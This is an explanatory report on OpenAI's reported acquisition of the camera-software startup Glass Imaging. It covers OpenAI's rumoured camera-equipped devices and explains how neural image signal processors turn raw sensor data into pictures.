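# OpenAI's purchase of Glass Imaging and its plans for AI devices with cameras

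## What did OpenAI buy, and what is known about the deal?

Glass Imaging is a small company in Los Altos, California, that writes software to improve the pictures from small cameras, especially those in phones. Ziv Attar and Tom Bishop, two former Apple engineers, founded it in 2019. On 14 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had bought the company in a deal that valued it at more than $300 million.

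News of the purchase came out in September. *OpenAI buys camera startup Glass Imaging for over $300m* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the Journal's report that OpenAI had quietly bought the company in the preceding months. Nobody has published the exact month. Attar was still speaking for Glass Imaging in June, when he told the photography site PetaPixel that the company was proud to see its software in a phone on sale. That hardly narrows down the date, since founders keep giving interviews while they negotiate a sale, and often after they have signed one.

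### Where the information comes from

The Journal's article is the only original source for the deal. The stories in TechCrunch, The Next Web, SiliconANGLE and elsewhere all rely on it, so they don't independently confirm the deal. The Journal attributes the purchase to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Telecompaper's *OpenAI buys smartphone camera startup Glass Imaging* attributes the price of more than $300 million to only "some of the unnamed people". Constantin cites The Information for the company's earlier valuation of about $100 million in a 2025 funding round, but The Information was also citing the Journal.

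Neither company had confirmed the purchase when Riley (2026) wrote about it in *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M* on the day of the report. OpenAI did not immediately answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Coverage of the deal stopped within days, and as of early December 2026 neither company appears to have confirmed it.

This silence is a little unusual for OpenAI. When it bought Software Applications Incorporated, the maker of an AI assistant for the Mac, OpenAI (2025) announced the deal on its own website. In July 2026 it told a reporter about its purchase of the applied AI firm Northslope, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI may have stayed quiet this time because buying a camera company reveals something about unreleased hardware. Still, it publicized its largest hardware purchase, the $6.5 billion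 deal for Jony Ive's startup io Products in May 2025, so it doesn't keep every hardware deal secret.

The purchase is still probably real. Several anonymous people described it to the Journal, and Glass Imaging had good reason to deny a false story because it sells to phone makers, who would not want their supplier owned by a company planning its own devices. The price is less certain because it comes from only some of those people, and no filing or company statement supports it.

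The company's history and funding are much better documented, because Glass Imaging and its investors have published most of the information. Most claims about image quality also come from them, so those claims call for caution. On its website, the company says its software reverses "lens aberrations and sensor imperfections" and promises to bring "DSLR quality to smartphones" (a DSLR is the bulky camera with interchangeable lenses that many professionals use).

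### What Glass Imaging sells

Every phone camera has a camera module, a small part that combines a lens with an image sensor. A phone with three rear cameras has three modules, each with its own optical flaws. The modules have to be tiny, which limits how much light they gather and how sharply they focus it.

The sensor outputs raw data, the brightness values it records before any processing into a picture. On most sensors, each pixel sits behind a filter of a single color, so raw data holds only one color value per pixel. It also contains random noise and blur from the lens.

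An image signal processor (ISP) turns raw data into a finished picture. It can be software or a circuit on the phone's main chip. Its usual jobs, according to Riley, are filling in the missing colors, reducing noise, sharpening, and merging several frames into one. An ordinary ISP does these one after another. Glass Imaging's product, GlassAI, is a neural ISP, meaning a trained neural network does most of this work. The company trains a separate network for each camera module.

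The models behind ChatGPT are multimodal, meaning they take in images or sound as well as text, so a user can photograph a broken bicycle and ask how to repair it. Qualcomm (2025), which makes chips for smart glasses, describes glasses with a camera and a microphone that handle voice commands, photos and gestures. In a device like that, the model normally works from the picture the ISP produces. This is the obvious reason for an AI company to want a better ISP, but it is a guess, because OpenAI has not explained the purchase.

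Glass Imaging sells software that runs on other companies' cameras. *OpenAI buys smartphone camera maker Glass Imaging for $300 million* (Sunil, 2026) incorrectly describes it as a company that makes cameras, an understandable mistake because the founders started out with hardware.

Glass Imaging first planned to redesign the phone camera from the lens up, according to LDV Capital's *Glass Imaging To Enable Smartphone Cameras To Replace Professional DSLR Cameras*. LDV Capital led the company's first funding round, so this is an enthusiastic investor's account. Attar said at the time that the new optics made room for sensors that collected about nine times as much light as traditional designs, and that AI corrected the distortions caused by the unusual lenses. At the company's offices, an LDV partner saw a module the size of a little finger, wired to an iPad, photograph a car's license plate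 a block and a half away.

By 2025, Glass Imaging had moved to working directly with camera manufacturers and building algorithms for their sensors and lenses, according to PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging Raises $20 Million Funding Round to Expand AI Imaging Tech* (2025). But it was still designing its own lenses. Slides from March 2026 show its prototype of an anamorphic lens (one that magnifies a scene differently across its width and its height) and a telephoto lens that it designed in simulation together with the network meant to correct it (Glass Imaging, 2026). So OpenAI presumably gained some skill in lens design as well as software. This could matter quite a lot because OpenAI plans its own devices and can choose the lens and the network together, while a software supplier usually has to work with the phone maker's lens.

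Honor, a Chinese phone maker, is the only customer named in the coverage with a product on sale. PetaPixel's *Years in the Making, Glass Imaging Is Delivering on its Promise* (2026) reports that the Honor 600 uses the software in place of a dedicated telephoto lens. Motorola, DJI and Apple also come up in the company's publicity, but as demonstrations, which don't show that they are customers. A 2024 funding announcement cited tests of the software on a Motorola phone, PetaPixel has seen it on a DJI drone, and Optics and Photonics News' *Glass Imaging Secures US$20 Million* includes a picture from an iPhone 15 Pro Max running GlassAI.

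### Funding and price

Glass Imaging raised money three times before the sale.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Seed | $2.2 million | LDV Capital | GroundUP Ventures |
| February 2024 | Extended seed | $9.3 million | GV | Future Ventures, Abstract Ventures, LDV Capital |
| May 2025 | Series A | $20 million | Insight Partners | GV, Future Ventures, Abstract Ventures |

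GV is the venture capital firm formerly called Google Ventures, and Insight Partners is a large investor in software companies. Praveen Akkiraju, a managing director at Insight, joined Glass Imaging's board as part of the 2025 round. LDV Capital says it led the 2021 round, while the business site Verdict reports that LDV and GroundUP led it jointly. The three amounts add up to $31.5 million, which fits both TechCrunch's "about $30 million" and the $32 million in the company's slides.

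A price of $300 million would be roughly three times the 2025 valuation and a little under ten times all the money that investors had put in. The investors' overall return would be lower than that second ratio, because the founders and staff presumably owned a good part of the company too. If the $100 million valuation included the $20 million invested in 2025, the investors in that round held about a fifth of the company, which would be worth $60 million at the sale price. If it did not, they held about a sixth, worth $50 million. They would therefore have received roughly two and a half to three times their money in at most sixteen months, assuming no later dilution and no special terms.

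The sum is small for OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI sees visions of Jony Ive* (2025) puts the io deal at almost $6.5 billion, and $300 million is about 4.6% of that. The 4.6% figure assumes that "more than $300 million" means close to $300 million. At $325 million, the share would be about 5%.

Headlines often turn the Journal's wording into a statement that OpenAI paid $300 million. This drops the "more than", and it also confuses a valuation with a payment. A valuation is a price for the whole company. What the buyer hands over can be less, and it need not be money. OpenAI's own deals show how far the two can diverge:

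- **io Products.** The deal valued the company at about $6.5 billion, but OpenAI already owned 23% of it. It therefore paid $5 billion for the rest, as the Texas television station NBC DFW reported, and it paid entirely in stock.
- **Statsig.** OpenAI bought this product-testing startup in 2025 for stock worth about $1.1 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Acquire Product Testing Startup Statsig, Appoints CTO of Applications*, quoting Reuters, notes that this figure assumed a value of $300 billion for OpenAI itself. In effect the sellers received a little under 0.4% of OpenAI, and what that is worth rises and falls with OpenAI's own valuation.

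An earlier stake is unlikely to explain much for Glass Imaging, since the startup's website does not list OpenAI as a backer. Payment in stock could well be part of the explanation, as could payments that depend on engineers staying for some years or the team meeting technical goals. Buyers of small technology companies often use such terms, and people who describe a deal to a reporter may or may not include them in the total.

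### What nobody has disclosed

Neither OpenAI nor Glass Imaging has published any terms. The main gaps are these:

- **Form of payment.** It could be cash, OpenAI stock or a mixture. OpenAI used stock for both io and Statsig, which makes stock a reasonable guess and no more.
- **Dates.** The Journal's "recent months" does not separate the signing of the deal from its closing, when ownership changes hands.
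- **Staff.** The startup directory Employbl gives Glass Imaging between 5 and 20 employees, while Zero G Talent's *Glass Imaging* has more than 25. Directories like these are often out of date. The number would help to show whether OpenAI was mainly buying a product or a team. At 25 people, $300 million comes to $12 million a head; at 10 people it is $30 million. The io deal, with about 55 engineers and designers, works out at nearly $120 million each, so Glass Imaging was not expensive by that standard.
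- **Existing customers.** Neither company has said whether Honor can go on using the software, or whether other phone makers can still license it.

Phone makers that use Glass Imaging's software may continue to need the company's help. Riley explains that Glass Imaging measures each combination of lens and sensor and then builds a network around its particular flaws. Honor 600 phones already sold will presumably keep taking pictures as before, but a phone maker that changes its camera module would need new measurements and a new network. It would have to ask Glass Imaging for them, and if the Journal is right, OpenAI now owns the company. In 2025 Erik Nordlander, a general partner at GV, praised Glass Imaging's "commitment to interoperability", meaning that its software was meant to run on many manufacturers' devices. An owner that builds its own devices has less reason to keep that commitment.

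## Which devices is OpenAI building, and which have cameras?

OpenAI has not yet publicly shown any device that might use Glass Imaging's software. Reporters have described the first one in some detail as a small home speaker with a camera and no screen. A phone may follow, and the leaks about it mostly concern its chips and camera. The reports on glasses, a lamp and earphones are much less detailed and don't mention cameras.

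### How the hardware effort began

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was interested in AI devices before his company had a team to build them. He invested his own money in Humane, a startup that made a wearable AI pin, and separately worked with former Apple designer Jony Ive on a personal AI device, according to Palazzolo and Clark in *OpenAI Makes a $60 Million Hardware Startup Bet*. The io Products deal followed in May 2025. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) puts its price at $6.4 billion, which is probably the usual $6.5 billion figure rounded differently.

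The io staff became OpenAI employees, but Ive did not. He leads the project from outside while still running LoveFrom, his independent design firm of 50 to 60 people in San Francisco (Forlini and Herrera, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*). LoveFrom does the design work and sets the look of the whole range. Forlini and Herrera see a risk of clashing visions in this arrangement. The arrangement could also affect Glass Imaging's engineers, who would presumably have to fit their optics into a body designed by LoveFrom.

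OpenAI's hardware group has grown fast from the roughly 55 people who came with io. By February 2026 more than 200 people were working on devices, according to Reuters' *OpenAI developing AI devices including smart speaker, The Information reports* (2026), and in July Forlini and Herrera put the group at more than 400. The two later counts may not cover the same jobs. Even 200 people is a lot for one speaker, which fits OpenAI's talk of several products.

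### What OpenAI has said on the record

OpenAI's public statements are mostly about when it will show the device and how the device will feel to use. In the video announcing the io deal, OpenAI said it would share the work "next year", meaning 2026. In an on-stage interview with Ive in November 2025, Altman called the early prototypes "simple" and said the device would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". He has also described it as more "peaceful" than a smartphone. The remark about awareness suggests a camera but doesn't confirm one, because a microphone and access to someone's email would also reveal a good deal about their life.

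Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, discussed the device's schedule at Davos in January 2026, and two Axios articles report his remarks differently. *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying the company is "on track" to unveil the device in the second half of the year. *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026) reports that he gave the same period for the device's release and called it only the "most likely" timeline. The first version fits later reports better, since they put the announcement in 2026 and sales in 2027.

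In a July 2026 interview with the journalist Joanna Stern, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company was working on a "family of devices" that would be useful in daily life and were "coming soon" (Gangwar, 2026, *Not just one*). He did not give a date or describe any product.

Court filings describe the device Ive designed as neither wearable nor in-ear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). This rules out the pin and the earphones as the first product.

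OpenAI already sells one piece of hardware, the Codex Micro, a $230 miniature keypad for controlling its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI made the keypad with the keyboard company Work Louder, and it reached customers in July 2026. Reporters who call the speaker OpenAI's "first device" mean the company's first consumer product from the io team.

### The speaker

The Information, a technology news site, described the speaker in February 2026. The Financial Times described it in July, and Bloomberg published longer accounts in July and August. All three relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have talked to more than one newsroom. But the accounts agree that the device is portable, is meant for the home, and has a camera but no screen. That makes the speaker by far the best supported of the reported products. OpenAI had not announced it and did not answer questions about it, according to BGR's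 *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed*.

Bloomberg's August report, as TechSpot summarizes it, has the fullest physical description of the speaker. It is doughnut-shaped, has a high-quality metal body, and is about the size of a hockey puck, which would make it roughly 7.6 cm across. *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026), a Financial Times story that ran in The Irish Times, calls it "palm-sized". A rechargeable battery lets the owner carry it from room to room. Lights show when it is listening, and some of its parts move when it responds.

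The moving parts are supposed to make the device seem alive. Bloomberg's sources described it as a humanlike companion, and OpenAI's staff call it a computer built for AI rather than a speaker, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. The device is planned to control appliances, play music, answer questions and respond to messages. It would draw on personal information such as emails to learn about its owner. It would use GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice technology, for conversation, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026).

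The February report said the camera would let the speaker take in information about its users and their surroundings. ChannelNews' *OpenAI Tipped To Launch AI Smart Speaker With Camera* adds, from the same report, that the speaker could identify objects on nearby surfaces and would recognize faces in a way similar to Face ID, the iPhone's face-unlock system. Bloomberg's versions say only that cameras and other sensors would supply the AI with visual information.

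An ordinary color camera is enough to recognize a mug on a table. To recognize a face securely, Face ID projects infrared dots onto it and measures its shape, so that a photograph cannot fool the system. If OpenAI wants similar security, the speaker probably needs an infrared sensor as well as a normal camera. This might explain why the Financial Times and Bloomberg's August report mention "cameras" where the earlier reports mention one, though the plural might equally be loose wording. The camera's resolution and field of view appear to be unreported, as does whether it would stay on all the time.

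**Price.** Two people with knowledge of the plans told The Information they expected a price of $200 to $300. Bloomberg reported a higher range in August, $300 to $400. The newer figure is probably more accurate, since a company knows its costs more exactly as production approaches, and a metal body with moving parts is expensive to make. OpenAI could still set a different price.

**Dates.** The schedule has slipped, as successive accounts show:

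- **May 2025:** OpenAI aims to ship by late 2026, according to MacRumors (2025). It also hopes to reach 100 million units faster than any company has done with a new product.
- **September 2025:** The Information reports a target of late 2026 or early 2027, as MacRumors' *Apple Losing Talent to OpenAI* (2025) relates.
- **February 2026:** MacRumors (2026) reports a delay to 2027. Later that month The Information gives February 2027 as the earliest shipping date.
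- **July 2026:** OpenAI still plans to unveil the product in 2026 and release it in 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*, summarizes.
- **August 2026:** Bloomberg says only that the launch will come sometime in 2027.

Measured from the end of 2026, the delay is therefore at least a month or two and could be as long as a year. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given up on shipping in 2026 before Apple sued in July of that year, so the lawsuit did not cause the delay. The same article cites earlier reports of trouble with the assistant's personality, with privacy, and with finding chips powerful enough to run OpenAI's models on a mass-market device. Any of these could have delayed the product.

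By July the speaker seemed nearly finished. A source told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI had finalized the design of its first device. MacRumors' *Apple's OpenAI Lawsuit Threatens iPhone Rival Plans* (2026) relays a similar account from Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, whose source warned that the dates could still change while OpenAI reviewed Apple's claims.

The most recent information comes from OpenAI's response to that lawsuit, filed on 27 November 2026. According to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI countersues Apple, alleging trade secret theft and supplier pressure* (2026), OpenAI accuses a former employee of taking files about an unreleased device, including images and supplier information. The filing also concerns a supplier that does anodizing for OpenAI. Anodizing hardens and often colors the surface of a metal, usually aluminum, so this detail fits Bloomberg's description of a metal body. It also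 suggests that OpenAI has begun having parts finished in a factory, though they could be prototypes. OpenAI appears not to have unveiled a device by early December, which leaves it less than four weeks to keep to Lehane's schedule.

### The phone

Almost every detail about an OpenAI phone comes from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who follows companies that make phone parts. In April 2026 he described an "AI agent phone" that would replace separate apps with a continuous interface that responds to the user's situation. He argued that only a phone captures everything an agent needs to know about its user at a given moment, including location, activity and communication. OpenAI would have to control both the hardware and the operating system to make full use of that information.

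Kuo first expected mass production in 2028. By early May he had moved his estimate to the first half of 2027, as Android Authority (2026) reported. He linked the change to OpenAI's planned stock market listing and to growing competition. He also first named Qualcomm as a possible chip supplier, then said MediaTek would probably be the only one, with a customized version of its Dimensity 9600 processor.

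The phone's best-known feature is its image signal processor, which Kuo says will have a better HDR pipeline. HDR (high dynamic range) keeps detail in both the bright and dark parts of a scene, such as a sunny window and the room around it. He says the improvement is meant to help the phone sense the real world. Two AI processors would let the phone handle images and language at the same time.

Sunny Optical, a Chinese maker of lenses and camera modules, has won component orders for two OpenAI devices, according to MacRumors' summary of the phone reports. The orders are likely for camera modules. The two devices could well be the speaker and the phone, the only ones with both a reported camera and a 2027 date, but this is a guess. The Chinese technology writer 张 (2026) argues in *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* that OpenAI is building a pair of eyes that surround the user, citing the speaker's camera, the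 phone's image processor and the Sunny Optical orders. This evidence is thin for such a broad claim, since it covers only two products, one of which has a single main source.

There are good reasons to doubt the phone's schedule. Gurman also reports that OpenAI wants to make an iPhone-style device, but he calls this the eventual goal and expects a simpler product first. Altman and Ive had earlier said they did not want to make a device with a screen. However, 张 notes that on the day of Kuo's first report, Altman posted that it was time to rethink operating systems and user interfaces. This fits a phone project but hardly confirms one. Kuo's forecast of about 30 million phones shipped over 2027 and 2028 depends on development staying on track, and an analyst who sees orders for parts cannot tell whether a company will later cancel them.

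OpenAI may well be working on a phone, since Kuo and Bloomberg both describe such a project. Production in the first half of 2027 is much less certain.

### Glasses, lamp, earphones and other ideas

**Glasses.** The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had talked to suppliers about glasses, and in February 2026 that they would probably not be ready for mass production until 2028. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) says OpenAI is only "considering" them. These reports do not mention a camera. The glasses would need one for an AI model to see what the wearer sees, but they could offer only sound, as some smart glasses do.

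The **lamp** also comes from The Information's February report. MacRumors lists it among the products in development, while Reuters calls it a possibility. The description doesn't include a camera, and there is no clear release date. According to MacRumors' July overview, some products other than the speaker and phone could be cancelled.

**Earphones.** Reports in January 2026 described earphones code-named Sweetpea. Around the same time, India TV's *OpenAI’s first AI hardware could launch soon* (2026) reported that the first product might be an audio wearable and would ship in 2027. The court filings contradict this account of the first device, but they don't rule out an audio wearable later. MacRumors still listed earphones as a possibility in July. The coverage mentions no camera, and an audio product would not need one.

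Earphones also featured in a hoax, a fake Super Bowl advertisement that a Reddit post circulated in February. In it, the actor Alexander Skarsgård wore silver headphones and tapped a shiny puck. Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian was among those who shared it. The puck happens to resemble the speaker that Bloomberg described six months later.

**Pin, pen and voice recorder.** The Information's September 2025 report included a digital voice recorder and a wearable pin. Leaks in January 2026 added a pen. The evidence for these devices is the weakest on the list, because suppliers often discuss products that a customer never makes. Forlini and Herrera still mentioned the pin in July, but only as a rumor.

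| Device | Camera reported? | Reported date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Yes, one or more | Unveiling in 2026, sales in 2027 | The Information, via Reuters; Bloomberg, via Constantin, Mendes and TechSpot; Financial Times, via The Irish Times |
| Phone | Yes | Mass production in the first half of 2027, previously 2028 | Kuo, via Android Authority and MacRumors |
| Glasses | No mention | Mass production in 2028 at the earliest | The Information, via Reuters |
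| Lamp | No mention | No clear date | The Information, via MacRumors |
| Earphones | No mention | 2027 in early leaks, now unclear | TechSpot; India TV |
| Pin, pen or voice recorder | No mention | No clear date | The Information, via MacRumors; India TV |

### The investment in Opal

OpenAI backed another camera company before Glass Imaging. Palazzolo and Clark reported that OpenAI's startup fund was leading a $60 million funding round for Opal, a maker of high-end webcams formerly called Opal Camera. SiliconANGLE (2024) covered the news in August 2024 and said Opal planned AI devices that would serve as "creative tools".

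WIRED's *Flush With Cash From OpenAI, Opal Is Making an AI-Powered Audio Gadget* (2026) puts OpenAI's funding lower, at $40 million, and says the deal closed in the first quarter of 2025. The two numbers may both be right if OpenAI put in $40 million of a $60 million round. The round may also have shrunk before it closed. WIRED values Opal at around $275 million. At that valuation, $40 million would buy about 15% of the company, but the valuation may be newer than the investment. Opal declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond.

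OpenAI's investment in Opal shows some interest in small hardware companies, but it is little evidence of which OpenAI devices will have cameras. Altman was an early customer for Opal's C1 webcam, and his team visited the company's offices. However, Opal is now using the money to develop an audio gadget. OpenAI also holds only a stake in Opal, whereas it reportedly bought Glass Imaging outright.

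### Which device would suit Glass Imaging's software?

OpenAI has not linked Glass Imaging to any product, so which device would use its software is a matter of inference. Glass Imaging built the software for phones and has also pitched it for wearables and drones. No prominent reports describe an OpenAI drone, so the remaining candidates are the phone, the speaker and possibly the glasses.

The phone is the best technical match for Glass Imaging's technology. GlassAI already runs on the Honor 600, and phone owners notice when their photos are poor. Kuo's emphasis on the phone's image signal processor also fits. He described it in May, about four months before the news of the purchase, so OpenAI seems to have cared about this part of the phone whether or not it already had Glass Imaging in mind.

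Glass Imaging probably joined OpenAI too late to redesign the image processor in a phone due in early 2027, because engineers have to settle a chip's circuits many months before mass production. OpenAI could add a neural ISP much later, since it can run as software on the phone's AI processors. The software would take processing time and battery power from the assistant, although the second AI processor Kuo describes might give the phone enough capacity for both.

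The speaker is a more certain product but a worse match for Glass Imaging's software. Its small body leaves room for only a tiny lens, and homes are often dim, so its raw data will probably be noisy, which the software is meant to deal with. But if OpenAI had finalized the design by July, the engineers would most likely have to train a network for a camera module they hadn't chosen. The speaker also has no screen, so better pictures would be worth the effort mainly if they helped the AI model recognize things or if owners could view them on another device. The telephoto quality that Glass Imaging advertises for phones matters less for a camera pointed at objects on a nearby table.

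Glasses might benefit most from Glass Imaging's technology in the long run. A camera in a spectacle frame has to be smaller and lighter than one in a phone, which makes its optical flaws harder to avoid. Production in 2028 would also leave time to design the lens and the neural network together, as Glass Imaging has already tried with its prototype lenses. Battery life would be a serious problem, because a frame has little room for a battery and a neural ISP does a lot of computation for every picture. The glasses could send raw data to a phone for processing, but sending that much data also uses power.

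If the software reaches customers in an OpenAI product in 2027, it will most likely be in the speaker, simply because that is the device most likely to be on sale by then. But the purchase makes more sense if OpenAI is serious about a phone or glasses, because a speaker that needs to tell a mug from a medicine bottle could probably do that with an ordinary camera module and the image processor that comes with its chip.

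## How does Glass Imaging's software turn sensor data into a picture?

An ordinary ISP corrects the blur, missing colors and noise in raw data one after another, while GlassAI corrects most of them together. This matters because the three faults affect one another.

### How a small camera forms a picture

A real lens spreads the light of a distant streetlamp into a small blurred spot on the sensor, called the point spread function, whereas a perfect lens would focus it onto a single point. The lens also spreads the light from every other point in the scene, so the sensor receives the sum of the overlapping spots.

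Each pixel then records only the light that passes its color filter. In the most common arrangement, the Bayer pattern, half the pixels record green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. A full-color picture needs three values per pixel, so software has to estimate two thirds of them. The sensor also adds noise. One formula covers all of this:

$$y = M(k * x) + n$$

- $x$ is the picture that a perfect camera would have taken, with all three colors at every pixel.
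- $k$ is the point spread function.
- $*$ stands for convolution, which replaces every point of $x$ with a copy of $k$, scaled to that point's brightness, and adds up the copies.
- $M$ is the color filter pattern, which keeps one color per pixel and drops the other two.
- $n$ is the noise.
- $y$ is the raw data.

*Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026), a benchmark for software that corrects lens blur, uses this formula without $M$. It applies the formula to small patches of the picture, one color at a time, because the blur varies from the center to the corners and between red, green and blue. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Lens Blur Fields* that the blur also depends on the focus setting and the subject's distance.

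An image processor receives $y$ and has to estimate $x$. It can't do so exactly, because $M$ has discarded information and $n$ is random. Blur makes the estimate worse by weakening fine detail. If the lens reduces the contrast of a pattern of thin stripes to a tenth of its true value, software can multiply the contrast by ten, but this also multiplies the noise at that scale by ten.

Even a flawless lens produces some blur, because light waves spread out when they pass through an opening. This effect, called diffraction, turns a point of light into a spot about $2.44 \lambda N$ wide, where $\lambda$ is the light's wavelength and $N$ is the lens's f-number (its focal length divided by the width of its opening). For 0.55-micron green light and an f/1.8 lens, the spot is 2.44 × 0.55 × 1.8 ≈ 2.4 microns wide, which spans nearly five 0.5-micron pixels.

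A wider opening (a lower f-number) shrinks the diffraction spot, but it also admits steeper rays at the edge of the lens. These rays are harder to focus, so the blur from the lens's own flaws (its aberrations) grows. Phone makers increasingly face this trade-off as pixels shrink. *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (Li, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by seven members of Glass Imaging's staff, traces the pixels of telephoto cameras from 1.0 micron in the iPhone 7 Plus to 0.5 microns in the Oppo Find X9 Pro.

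Small pixels are also noisier. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that catches 400 on average is typically off by the square root of 400, or 20, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 400/20 = 20. A pixel half as wide has a quarter of the area and catches 100 photons, for a ratio of 100/10 = 10. Li and colleagues simulate bright light at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels and a dark room at 15 decibels. If photon noise is the only noise, that is roughly 3,200 and 32 photons per pixel.

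Phones often deal with this by combining pixels. The Honor 600's main camera has 200 million pixels about 0.56 microns wide, in blocks of 16 that share one filter color, according to PetaPixel. Normally the phone adds up each block to make one pixel 2.24 microns wide, which collects sixteen times the light and has four times the signal-to-noise ratio. It loses that advantage when it zooms in, because it has to use the small pixels individually. The blocks also leave four-pixel gaps between samples of the same color along a row, compared with one-pixel gaps in a Bayer pattern.

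### How a conventional image processor works

The order of the stages in a conventional ISP varies between phones, but each stage takes an earlier stage's output as its input, including any errors.

**Color reconstruction**, or demosaicing, fills in each pixel's missing colors from neighboring pixels. The simplest method averages them. For example, a green pixel might sit just on the white side of a vertical edge, with white on the left and black on the right. The nearest red pixel to its left is in the white area and reads 100, and the nearest one to its right is in the black area and reads 0, so the average is 50. The blue pixels above and below are both on the white side and read 100. The pixel should be white, with all three colors at 100, but red at 50 makes it cyan. Better methods look for edges before averaging, but noise and blur make edges harder to find.

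**Noise reduction** averages pixels that look alike. The conventional ISP that Li and colleagues built for comparison filters color much more heavily than brightness, because demosaicing leaves colored speckles. This can remove the cyan fringe but also drain the color from a thin red thread. In PetaPixel's *New Neural Network Could Majorly Improve Smartphone Photography* (2023), Attar blamed heavy color filtering for dull fine detail in iPhone pictures. Demosaicing also makes noise harder to filter by copying one noisy pixel's error into the estimates for its neighbors. The resulting blotch looks more like real texture than a single speckle would.

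**Sharpening** usually works by blurring a copy of the picture, subtracting the copy from the original and adding some of the difference back to the original. This increases contrast at edges, but also in leftover noise and any remaining cyan fringe. It can't restore stripes that noise reduction has averaged into flat gray, because blurring flat gray leaves it unchanged and there is no difference to add.

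**Merging** combines several frames taken in quick succession. Many phones do this early, on the raw data. Averaging ten frames cuts random noise by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), but it doesn't reduce lens blur, which is the same in every frame. If the phone lines up the frames badly or someone moves, the average contains a doubled edge that later sharpening makes more obvious.

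Further steps set the white balance, correct the colors and adjust the brightness for a screen.

Researchers widely accept that errors build up in this way. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) credits the point to earlier work by Heide and colleagues, who proposed merging the stages, and both *FreqAdapt* (2026) and *RPBA-Net* (2026) repeat it. All these papers propose replacements for the conventional ISP, so emphasizing its faults helps their case. Shivansh Rao, a machine learning engineer at Glass Imaging, went further, telling PetaPixel that each step discards information that later steps can never recover. This is true of averaging but too strong for white balance, which mostly multiplies each color by a constant that a later step could divide out.

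The conventional design also has advantages. Much of it runs on dedicated circuits that are fast and use little power, and engineers can inspect each stage's output to find the source of a fault. Its main drawback is the labor it requires. In CXOTalk's *Ex-Apple Engineers*, an interview with Glass Imaging's founders, Attar estimated that a phone maker has a few hundred to a few thousand people adjusting these stages for several months before a launch. He was selling the alternative, so his estimate may be high.

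### How GlassAI works

Glass Imaging starts by putting a phone in an automated lab to measure its camera module. Attar told CXOTalk that an engineer could take similar measurements by hand by photographing a chart of black squares on a white background and looking at the raw data. If an edge takes four pixels to go from black to white, the lens has blurred it. A green tint on one side of the edge and magenta on the other shows that the lens focuses colors differently.

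The engineer would then have to repeat this across the whole sensor, under different kinds and levels of light, and at distances from a few centimeters to many meters. The blur also changes when the image stabilizer shifts the lens or the autofocus slightly misses. Attar guessed that this would take one person about a year per camera. He said the lab needs 20 or 30 minutes of human setup and then collects terabytes of data in a few hours to two days.

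Comparing Glass Imaging's lab with a year of handwork is generous to the lab, because there are faster ways to measure blur. *Unsupervised Imaging Inverse Problems with Diffusion Distribution Matching* (2025) also describes measuring a point spread function as laborious and usually requiring printed patterns or special screens. But Lin and colleagues captured the images they needed in under five minutes by photographing patterns on an ordinary monitor at different focus settings. They then trained a small network to give the blur at any position and focus setting. Glass Imaging's lab still does considerably more, because it has to measure noise in many kinds of light as well as blur.

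**Making training pairs.** A training pair consists of raw data and the clean picture that the network should produce from it. Such pairs are hard to get from ordinary photography because two cameras can't take the same picture from the same spot at the same moment. *Lightweight Unpaired Smartphone ISP Transfer with Semantic Pseudo-Pairing* (2026) avoids this problem by matching patches from different photos that show similar things.

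Li and colleagues simulated their pairs, following the formula above almost term by term. They modeled a phone's telephoto lens at 51 wavelengths of light to get its point spread function. Then they used that function to blur clean images, applied the 16-pixel filter pattern and added noise. They did this for five hypothetical cameras with different pixel sizes and trained a network for each on more than 11,000 pairs. They kept 159 other images for testing.

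For real cameras, the authors say only that the pairs typically come from the company's automated measurements. The lab could measure $k$ and $n$ and then simulate raw data from clean images, which is an established method. *Extreme-Quality Computational Imaging via Degradation Framework* (2021) used it for mobile cameras, and *A Physics-Informed Blur Learning Framework for Imaging Systems* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a deblurring network in a similar way. Alternatively, the lab could photograph known images on a screen and pair each raw frame with its original.

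Attar's mention of "terabytes" is some evidence that Glass Imaging uses real photographs. A 12-megapixel raw frame takes up about 24 megabytes at two bytes per pixel, so a terabyte holds roughly 40,000 of them. A description of the blur and noise would be far smaller. The company may well use both methods.

**Training the network.** For each pair, the training software runs the network on the raw data, compares the result with the clean picture and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference. Li and colleagues repeated this on the order of 100,000 times per network. Each network has about 4.5 million weights, far fewer than the models behind ChatGPT. Along with the raw data, the network receives a description of the noise and exposure at each pixel, so it can process dark and bright pictures differently.

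The network computes each output pixel from an area of the raw data 150 to 200 pixels wide. The area has to be wider than the point spread function, because light from one point of the scene lands on several pixels and the network needs all of them to reconstruct that point. A wide area also helps with color, since the network can use it to tell which pixels belong to the same thread.

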